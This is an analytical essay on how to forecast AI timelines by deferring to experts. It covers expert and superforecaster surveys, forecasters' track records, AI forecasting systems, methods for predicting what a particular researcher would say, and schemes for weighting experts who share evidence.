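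The same institute now surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The 2050 forecast that Lee compared with Benaich's undefined "AGI 2027" comes from the panel's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, which the institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

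The panel's definition of AGI sets a standard based on the top 10% of professionals and includes a limit on cost. The system must also be commercially available and meet that standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, measured against how people performed in 2025. In a footnote, the institute describes the bar as "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is even harder to meet.

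Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

People who quote 2050 as the panel's median usually leave out the assumption behind it. With the assumption included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 80% of 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person. But the correction moves the date by more than five years, which is more than the gap between many of the groups that forecasters argue about.

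Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier year, 2047. They also expected faster progress than the experts did on METR's time horizon, which measures the length, in human working time, of the software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. A forecaster who ignores superforecasters because of their 2022 record is therefore rejecting views that many of them no longer hold.

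Their new forecasts may still underestimate the pace of AI progress. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

### AI researchers at large

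The largest body of expert opinion is a series of surveys of published AI researchers, and it is also the hardest to turn into a date. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading journals and conferences. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked 774 of them when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

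The answers about tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, and the gaps in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also more than sixty years. These gaps are surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more sceptical. Some respondents may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

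The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight, which produced the well-known estimate of 2047.

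AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations. Instead of a median, it would quote a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary, but it gives someone who wants a date a 55-year range.

The researchers' record on nearer questions is mixed. In 2016 Grace asked 352 of them about 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their forecasts about right overall. But Kelsey Piper and a co-author concluded that progress in 2022 and 2023, when language models advanced quickly, had surprised most researchers, and superforecasters too. In late 2023, even after ChatGPT's release, the researchers thought a Millennium-type problem was 27 years away, which was not close to the right answer. The December 2024 survey that Todd used belongs to the same series. Its organisers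 announced the results in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", although the forecast date for the maths problem was still in the 2050s.

These surveys are useful for learning what researchers believe and how quickly their views are changing. They are much less useful for estimating when something will happen, unless the forecaster cares about the exact milestone in the question and has a view about which wording to trust.

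### Individual researchers and platforms

Few of the individuals whom people defer to on timelines have public scores. Some scores come from a contest in which 421 people forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Ajeya Cotra, who shared the top place in Clarke's survey with respondents' own views, finished third. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record elsewhere, finished fourteenth. Those are impressive rankings, but only ten questions produced a result.

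The contest's other entrants did well too. Most were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too high on one programming benchmark (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of \$16 billion, but it was \$30.4 billion. In contrast to the superforecasters, these entrants followed AI closely, took short timelines seriously and forecast benchmarks a year ahead quite accurately, though most had no formal forecasting credentials.

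The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%, and by August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures.

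Prediction platforms have a longer history and a more mixed record. In 2023, Open Philanthropy published an analysis of AI questions from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Adjusting every Metaculus forecast about AI toward faster progress would therefore have made some of them worse.

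### What a good record can't settle

All these scores are for questions that resolved within a few years, most of them about benchmarks or revenue. The milestones people want to forecast, such as TED-AI, are further off and need abilities that benchmarks may not measure, so someone could predict every FrontierMath score correctly and still be wrong about TED-AI by decades.

The 2025 contest gives a direct reason to worry about this, because entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains this with the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. They disagree about timelines largely because they disagree about how well benchmark scores measure real usefulness, and a year of benchmark results can't settle that.

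The tournament's organisers also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, and found correlations close to zero. This is limited evidence about AI timelines, because the estimates were about catastrophe and the accuracy scores covered all subjects, including hydrogen prices. People who are good at short-range AI questions may also be better at forecasting when AGI will arrive, but nobody has shown that they are.

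A researcher's good record may also come from a habit of making bold forecasts. Suppose one researcher always predicts twice the usual rate of progress and another always predicts the usual rate. When progress is rapid, the first will beat the second on almost every question, and an observer might conclude that the first understands AI better. If progress slows, the same habit will make the first researcher look foolish. Progress has been rapid for most of the last few years, so it is hard to tell from a researcher's record over that time whether they were insightful or just optimistic. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise say in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell who is well calibrated.

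People who put more trust in track records have two good replies. First, the errors were large and mostly in the same direction, so a group that gave a 2% chance to something that happened three years later has at least shown that its picture of AI was wrong. Second, short-range and long-range questions are now closer together in time. If a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could arrive in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, then forecasting SAR takes very nearly the same skill as forecasting one or two years ahead. This second reply is much weaker for TED-AI, and hardly applies for someone who thinks either milestone is thirty years away.

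Looking at questions where the bold answer was wrong partly solves the problem of bold forecasters. Todd expected rapid progress in agents and hardly any change in GDP, and was right about both. A researcher who had predicted the benchmark scores but also mass unemployment by 2026 would look optimistic rather than accurate. It also helps to check whether someone forecast the intermediate steps for the reasons that turned out to matter, although this requires reading their arguments, which deference was meant to make unnecessary.

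For forecasting SAR in the next few years, the track records are a reason to prefer people who follow AI closely and publish numerical forecasts, with company leaders' dates moved somewhat later. For TED-AI, the records give much less reason to prefer those people to LEAP's experts, so a forecaster should probably include both. Deciding how much weight to give each record is a separate problem, because many of these people have learned from one another.

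### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems themselves became candidates for deference. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says these systems are usually a leading model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that gives it special prompts and tools and takes it through a long research process. Anyone can ask one a question and get a probability for far less than a team of human forecasters costs.

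In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, announced that several of these systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Some of the test's questions are about data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On the second kind of question, it ranked above their median forecast, which no AI had done before. "Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. If the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would still appear about one time in seven.

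Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone, with little chance to update, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. It also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the testers showed it, so the model may have been copying them. The institute acknowledges that the old baseline becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

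Contests with live human opponents address part of this objection. Metaculus regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against the ten best AI entries. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a lead far too small to be significant. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI entry. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. He works with a company that makes one of those systems, but a year earlier he had written that such systems couldn't compete with the best people. On ordinary questions, the best systems are now about as good as top human forecasters.

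But in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI progress an anomaly, a field in which top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress every year. Earlier in the summer, they had given a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Some of the experts he consulted don't think anything is wrong, and events given a 5% chance by a well-calibrated forecaster should happen one time in twenty. But Todd's list contains many misses in the same direction, which bad luck on one maths problem doesn't explain. A system that forecasts as well as superforecasters in general may have inherited their weakness on AI.

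Timeline questions also differ from the test questions in form. A ForecastBench question may resolve within weeks, so a system's developers can quickly see whether a change has improved it, which they can't do with questions about TED-AI. Many timeline forecasts are conditional too, such as those that assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. In the institute's tests about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. Alexander's sources thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

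A forecaster who consults one of these systems also needs to know which sources its answer is based on. If its answer about AGI comes mostly from Metaculus and a few well-known blog posts, adding it to a model that already includes Metaculus and those bloggers counts the same opinions twice. Questions that will resolve soon are safer, such as the longest time horizon METR will report by next March or Anthropic's revenue next summer. The system's record is most relevant to such questions, and the forecaster can soon check whether it underestimated the pace of progress again.

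## Predicting what a particular researcher would say

A forecaster who gives weight to a researcher often finds that the researcher has never published a number for the question. The policy analyst had this problem with both of her researchers and guessed that they would say 60% and 35%. An error in such a guess shifts the final forecast in proportion to that researcher's weight. If the first researcher would have said 80%, the analyst should have ended up at 41% instead of 35%.

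### From old statements to a current forecast

The forecaster starts by collecting what the researcher has said about timelines, along with the date, wording and setting of each statement. A figure from a paper she worked on for months is better evidence than one she gave on a podcast. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 tournament, recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she was an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%. Karger also describes a survey in which members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. After his team showed them the probabilities of eight or ten rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. Probabilities about timelines are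 less extreme and probably shift less easily, but a quick answer to an interviewer still needs a wide margin of error.

The milestone has to match too. In *Timelines to what?*, a post about planning a career around AI, the writer mostly defers to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, on AI capabilities, which gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. The post also has a distribution for when people will make the decisions that matter most to how AI turns out, which Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. It puts 15% of those decisions' importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later, so the halfway point comes some years after 2031. Someone could fairly call either distribution "Greenblatt's timelines", but neither is a forecast of TED-AI.

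To get from one milestone to another, the forecaster needs the researcher's own view of the gap between them. Tadepalli and the November forecasters disagree about exactly this, so using the wrong person's gap could move the date by years. Logic sets one limit. If anything that counts as TED-AI would also count as the researcher's "AGI", then for every date $t$

$$P(\text{TED-AI by } t) \le P(\text{AGI by } t).$$

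Dates and conditions need the same care. "By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. A researcher may also be assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. To drop that assumption, the forecaster needs her probability of a slowdown, $s$:

$$P(\text{by } t) = (1-s)\,P(\text{by } t \mid \text{no slowdown}) + s\,P(\text{by } t \mid \text{slowdown}).$$

If a researcher gives TED-AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks the chance of a slowdown is 25%, her unconditional probability is 32.5%.

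The researcher's forecast may also reflect other people's opinions. Karger saw an expert in the tournament base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster objected that this was only deference to one philosopher. Some people publish their estimates from both before and after considering other people's views. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander starts from a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction and lowers it to 20–25% after considering the tournament's much lower estimates. A deference model should usually predict the first number, especially if the forecaster is also consulting the people the researcher defers to.

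If she has said how much she defers and to whom, the forecaster can undo it. Suppose her all-things-considered probability is $p$, and she puts weight $d$ on a group whose average is $q$. Her independent impression is then

$$\frac{p - dq}{1-d}.$$

The analyst reached 35% by giving half the weight to two researchers, whose weighted average was 50%, so anyone who knew this could work out that her own estimate before deferring was 20%. Few people report such weights, so the forecaster will usually have to guess them.

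The last adjustment is for what has happened since she spoke. The best guide is how she reacted to earlier surprises, including whether she moved her dates, how far, and which kinds of evidence she dismissed. Someone who thinks benchmarks reveal little about real usefulness won't react much to a record score. A prediction of what she would say today should leave out news she probably hasn't seen. Elga's idea of a guru rests on a separate question, which is what she would say after hearing that news. Nobody can check an answer to that question until she has heard it.

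The forecaster then writes down an 80% range for the researcher's answer and either asks her or waits for her next statement. Over many such guesses, about four in five answers should fall inside the ranges. The procedure is worth the trouble only if the guesses also come closer than both repeating her last published number and assuming that she agrees with the forecaster.

### An example with invented numbers

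Suppose a researcher called Vera said on a podcast in February 2026 that her median for AGI was the end of 2032, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. That December, a forecaster wants to know Vera's independent impression of when TED-AI will arrive, without that assumption.

It is easiest to work with the wait, counted from the end of 2026, because a two-year mistake matters more when the wait is three years than when it is thirty. Each step changes Vera's median wait and adds some uncertainty about what she would say. The table gives this uncertainty as a standard deviation on the natural logarithm of the wait, so 0.25 means roughly 25% either way. If the errors at different steps are independent, their variances add, and after $k$ steps the total is

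$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}.$$

| Step | Vera's median wait | Uncertainty added | Her median date | 80% range for her median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her statement about AGI | 6 years | 0.10 | end of 2032 | early 2032 to late 2033 |
| Change AGI to TED-AI | 9 years | 0.25 | end of 2035 | mid-2033 to late 2039 |
| Allow for a slowdown | 10 years | 0.10 | end of 2036 | late 2033 to mid-2041 |
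| Remove her deference | 9 years | 0.10 | end of 2035 | early 2033 to early 2040 |
| Add news since February | 6 years | 0.30 | end of 2032 | mid-2030 to mid-2037 |

By AGI, Vera meant AI that can do most office jobs, and she once said that matching the top experts would take 50% longer. She thinks a slowdown is unlikely, so allowing for one adds only a year. She also said she had added about a year because colleagues she respects are more sceptical, and the forecaster subtracts that year. The last step is the least certain. Vera changed her dates a lot after earlier jumps in coding ability, and the forecaster guesses that this year's progress would shorten her remaining timeline by a third.

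The median is still 2032, but it is now for a harder milestone, and the range has grown from less than two years to about seven. Somebody who had carried over "2032" would have got the same median by luck, without knowing how uncertain it was. The change of milestone and the news account for more than four-fifths of the final variance, so asking Vera one question about either would help far more than listening to the podcast again.

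The table covers only the forecaster's doubt about Vera's median. Vera is herself unsure when TED-AI will arrive, and the model needs both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose her own distribution for the wait has a standard deviation of 0.8 on the same scale, and that both distributions are bell-shaped on that scale. Together they have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.43^2} \approx 0.91.$$

If the forecaster were certain of Vera's median, her 80% interval for TED-AI would run from early 2029 to late 2043. Including doubt about the median widens the interval to late 2028 through early 2046. The chance of TED-AI before 2030 rises only from 19% to 22%, but the chance before 2028 nearly doubles, from 1.3% to 2.4%. For the analyst's question, $\hat{p}$ in the deference formula is 22%.

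The errors may not be independent, though, because a forecaster who expects AI soon may lean toward early dates at every step. If all five errors were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add, giving 0.85 instead of 0.43.

### How well people predict each other's forecasts

Most of the evidence on predicting other people's forecasts comes from groups, particularly from reciprocal scoring, the method the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can settle soon, or at all. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. Someone who wants to match careful, accurate people should try to work out the truth, because those people will probably reach it too.

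In their model, a forecaster reports a number $f$ and cares about being close both to the truth, $\theta$, and to the others' average forecast, $\bar f$. If $\alpha$ and $\pi$ are the strengths of these two motives, she loses $\alpha(f-\theta)^2 + \pi(f-\bar f)^2$, and her best report is

$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha + \pi},$$

where $E$ means what she expects. If she expects the others to be right on average, the two expectations are equal and she reports her honest estimate. If she expects them to be too high by $b$, she raises her report by $\pi b/(\alpha+\pi)$ and no longer says what she believes.

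Forecasters could also match each other's forecasts without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same forecast for the number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, or all repeat a figure from a quick search. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the research properly, their best chance of matching is to do it too.

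Their first experiment tested whether this works on questions with known answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win \$100 for being close to the outcome, a second group for being close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a control group only by lottery. The typical person aiming at the outcome beat the typical control by 0.19 standard deviations of the control group's scores, and the typical person aiming at the superforecasters did so by 0.18. When the researchers scored whole distributions instead of medians, the advantages were 0.29 and 0.19, so predicting the panel worked slightly less well.

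This supports asking "what would a good forecaster say?" as a way of thinking about a question, but it is weaker evidence that people know what a good forecaster would say. The typical superforecaster beat the typical control by 0.53, so people paid to match superforecasters were still much less accurate than them and presumably often failed to predict their forecasts.

In the second experiment, in summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US Covid deaths under 13 policies. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They were much less accurate on total deaths. Their combined median for that year, without any new policy, was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. Skilled groups can agree closely and still share a large error. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted that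 they had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Superforecasters predicted these forecasts better than experts did, but Hadshar reports that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts together, so they may have already known what their colleagues thought. Experts had no similar advantage in predicting other experts, perhaps because a nuclear specialist and an AI specialist seldom discuss their views with each other. A forecaster should therefore allow a wider range when predicting a researcher from another circle, and a still wider one when predicting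 an individual rather than a group's median, because one person's quirks don't average out.

Participants who predicted others well also tended to give lower estimates of risk. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years) was 12%. Among the five experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, which measured how well they predicted others, it was 3%. The better judges may have been less worried, but the superforecasters' median was about 2%, so an expert who held a similar view and assumed everyone agreed would have predicted the superforecasters well without any special insight.

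### When the simulated expert is the forecaster

People tend to overestimate how far others agree with them, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament participants most convinced that AI is dangerous overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, despite the tournament's four months of discussion. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, gives a likely reason in an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to explain to them why he disagreed. This evidence covers only forecasts of risk by people worried about AI, but sceptics who talk mainly to other sceptics probably make the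 same mistake about dates.

It is sometimes reasonable for forecasters to project their own views onto a researcher. If a forecaster knows only that a researcher has read the same evidence, the forecaster's own view is a fair first guess at hers. Projection becomes a problem when there is better information about her, or when the forecaster treats her supposed agreement as support, because that agreement was inferred from the forecaster's own opinion.

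The damage is easy to work out. Suppose each guess lies a fraction $c$ of the way from the expert's true view, $p_i$, to the forecaster's own, $p_0$. Putting these guesses into the deference formula gives

$$p = \bigl[w_0 + c(1-w_0)\bigr]p_0 + (1-c)\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i.$$

The analyst meant to give her own view half the weight. If $c$ is 0.5, she is really giving it three-quarters.

A forecaster who later learns an expert's answer can estimate $c$:

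$$c = \frac{\text{guess} - \text{expert's answer}}{\text{own view} - \text{expert's answer}}.$$

If the forecaster's own view is 20%, their guess at the expert's view is 50% and the expert's real answer is 60%, then $c$ is 0.25. A single result like this could be chance, and the ratio is useless when the expert turns out to agree with the forecaster. But if $c$ is above zero in most of a dozen cases, the forecaster is probably projecting their own view onto the experts.

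A forecaster can also spot signs of poor predictions before any answers come in. The simulated experts' dates may be closer together than the same people's published forecasts. Those dates may also move whenever the forecaster's own date moves, even though none of the experts has said anything new. Another bad sign is that the forecaster can't name any belief the researcher holds about AI that the forecaster thinks is mistaken. Vera and the forecaster may agree about the date of TED-AI, but they are unlikely to agree about chips, benchmarks and the economics of research as well.

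The most demanding check is to write out the researcher's reasons and ask her whether she would accept the summary as her own. A guess that gets her date right but her reasons wrong will probably fail when the next piece of news arrives. If she is too busy to reply, someone who shares her views can stand in for her. A forecaster can also predict her answer to a related question she has already addressed, such as how much AI will add to GDP by 2028, and then look it up. A colleague with very different timelines can also try to predict what she would say. If the forecaster expects TED-AI in 2029, the colleague expects it in 2045, and both think she would say 2034, neither is likely to be merely describing their own view.

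### Language models as simulated experts

Language models learn from huge amounts of published writing, so asking one to answer as a particular researcher is an obvious shortcut. But researchers have mostly tested whether models can play types of expert rather than particular people. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), for instance, includes a prompt that tells a model it is a highly accurate superforecaster.

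In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as macroeconomist and futurist. Each copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers and could revise, for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies that had changed their answers less. On 100 Metaculus questions posted after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, and its probabilities were less extreme. The panel also seemed to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.053$).

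That is a good result for an inexpensive method, but it doesn't show that the roles behaved like the experts they represented. Barrett and colleagues compared the panel's forecasts with Metaculus and with actual outcomes, but did not ask any real macroeconomists. The panel's answers also varied partly because of a setting that makes a model's output more random. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people.

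Work on simulating groups has a similar limit. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) assigned one GPT-4o agent to each participant in several hundred real advisory groups, some made up of equals and others with a leader who had the final say. It tested whether the simulated groups responded to the experimental conditions in the same pattern as the human groups. A simulation could pass this test while getting individual members wrong, and someone deferring to a particular researcher needs to know what that researcher would say.

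*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) warns that polling many models can't replace asking real people, and that simulations are most reliable when they draw on data from the same survey. For timelines, the nearest equivalent is to give the model the researcher's recent answers to similar questions as well as her name. Even then, the model may repeat an older view of hers from its training data, or the average opinion of people who write like her. The forecaster can record the model's guesses and their own, then check which are closer to her real answers.

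A model is probably more useful for finding what Vera has said and when, and for arguing against the forecaster's guess. The forecaster's own opinion can also influence the model's answers. If someone spends an hour telling a model why TED-AI will arrive in 2029 and then asks what Vera would say, the answer may lean toward 2029 too. It is better to ask in a new conversation, before mentioning a date.

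## Setting the weights when experts share evidence

After estimating what each expert would say, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one. This is hard for AI timelines because few experts have enough scored forecasts to show who is more accurate, and most of them read the same papers and one another's posts. A forecaster who sets weights one person at a time can end up giving most of the weight to a single line of evidence. Giving roughly equal weight to each separate source of evidence, rather than to each person, usually works better.

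### Equal weights and weights by record

Suppose the forecaster knew how accurate each expert was, and the experts' errors were independent and centred on the truth. The best weights would then be

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is expert $i$'s typical error. An expert whose typical error is twice another's gets a quarter of the other's weight. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies this rule to one person and a group, and finds that even an outstanding expert should always give the group some weight. For yes-or-no judgments, *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) describes the equivalent rule, which weights each person by the logarithm of the odds that they are right. Someone who is right 80% of the time then counts about 3.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the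 time.

Nobody knows these accuracies, so the forecaster has to estimate them from past forecasts, and the estimates contain a lot of luck. Correlation makes the problem worse. If two experts' errors have correlation $r$, the best weight on the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Suppose the correlation $r$ between two experts' errors is 0.8. If they are equally accurate, each should get half the weight. But if the second expert's typical error is 25% larger, that expert's best weight is zero. This makes sense if the second expert knows only what the first knows and garbles some of it. But over ten questions, two equally accurate experts would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time by luck, and the formula would then wrongly discard one of them. With five experts, the forecaster must estimate five typical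 errors and ten correlations. Equal weights ignore real differences between experts but avoid the noise in these estimates. *A hypothesis test algorithm* (2024) proposes a test for whether weights based on past performance are likely to help or will "just add noise".

A forecaster's good record can quickly become a poor guide to accuracy. At the start of 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the economist Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of its panel of about 50 forecasters over the previous six months. Over the next six months, his forecasts of GDP growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) uses his case to introduce a comparison of three strategies: following the person with the best record, averaging everyone, and averaging a few people with good records. The comparison covers about 31,700 estimates from laboratory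 experiments and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The table shows each strategy's error as a fraction of the average person's error, so lower is better.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most accurate person in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Follow the most accurate person over all rounds so far | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
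| Average a small group chosen on the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average a small group chosen on all rounds so far | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Averaging everyone clearly beat following the best person. Small groups of two to ten people did about as well as the full average, and clearly beat it only when the researchers chose economists by their latest results. The published version, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), covered 90 datasets and found that groups of five did well in a wide range of settings.

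A small group works because several of the better people are easier to identify than the single best one, and because the first few opinions bring most of the benefit of averaging. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a classroom exercise in which Soll asks how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a water bottle. A single guess is off by \$45 on average, the average of two guesses by \$35, and the average of three by \$30. Soll says that choosing a small group is meant for cases with 30 or more candidates. Few people consult that many forecasters on AI timelines, so they have less to gain from dropping the weaker ones.

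People who choose which experts to rely on tend to pick too few. Mannes and colleagues had 80 students forecast interest rates over 24 rounds by relying on any of 11 economists. Half of the students had to choose either one economist or the average of all 11, and they chose a single economist 80% of the time. The other half could also average any subset, and they most often chose two economists. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 in every round. Many people may misunderstand averaging. When the researchers described five forecasters with errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, 67 of 96 adults said that the average of their forecasts would be off by 30. The error would be smaller than that whenever some of the forecasts were too high and others too low.

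With enough data, weighting forecasters by their track records can be more accurate than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, used 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. They measured how much each person contributed to the group's accuracy, kept those who improved it, and weighted them by their contributions. This was more accurate than unweighted averages. But Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, recommend such weights when the judges' accuracy is known and stable. That is a strong assumption for AI forecasters, who have few scored questions, mostly from a period of rapid progress. A good record is a reason to include someone, and perhaps to give them somewhat more than an equal share, but not to give them ten times another person's weight.

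### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, who studies expert judgment in risk analysis, developed a stricter way to use experts' records, which he calls the classical model. The experts answer test questions from their own field, and the analyst either knows the answers already or will soon. For each question, an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest.

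If the shares that actually fall in the four ranges are $s_1$ to $s_4$, and the ideal shares are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the expert's accuracy score over $N$ questions is

$$P\!\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well just by saying that anything might happen. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst can give zero to anyone whose accuracy score is below a cutoff.

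The weights can be very unequal. Suppose two researchers each answer ten questions about AI progress. The true answers fall in the first researcher's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives an accuracy score of about 0.83. They fall in the second researcher's ranges 0, 2, 4 and 4 times, which gives a score of about 0.006. The last four are questions where progress was faster than the second researcher thought plausible. Before the adjustment for narrow ranges, the first researcher gets almost 140 times as much weight as the second.

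Cooke's method usefully ignores reputation and tests whether experts know how uncertain they are, which a list of correct predictions doesn't do. But its accuracy score treats the ten outcomes as independent, so it penalises the second researcher far too heavily if all four surprises had the same cause, as those in the 2022 tournament may have had. Cooke would reply that whoever commissions the forecasts wants experts whose surprises are independent, so a run of surprises in one direction is a fault to penalise. That is reasonable if the next question is another benchmark, but for TED-AI the penalty could give nearly all the weight to whoever happened to be right about one trend.

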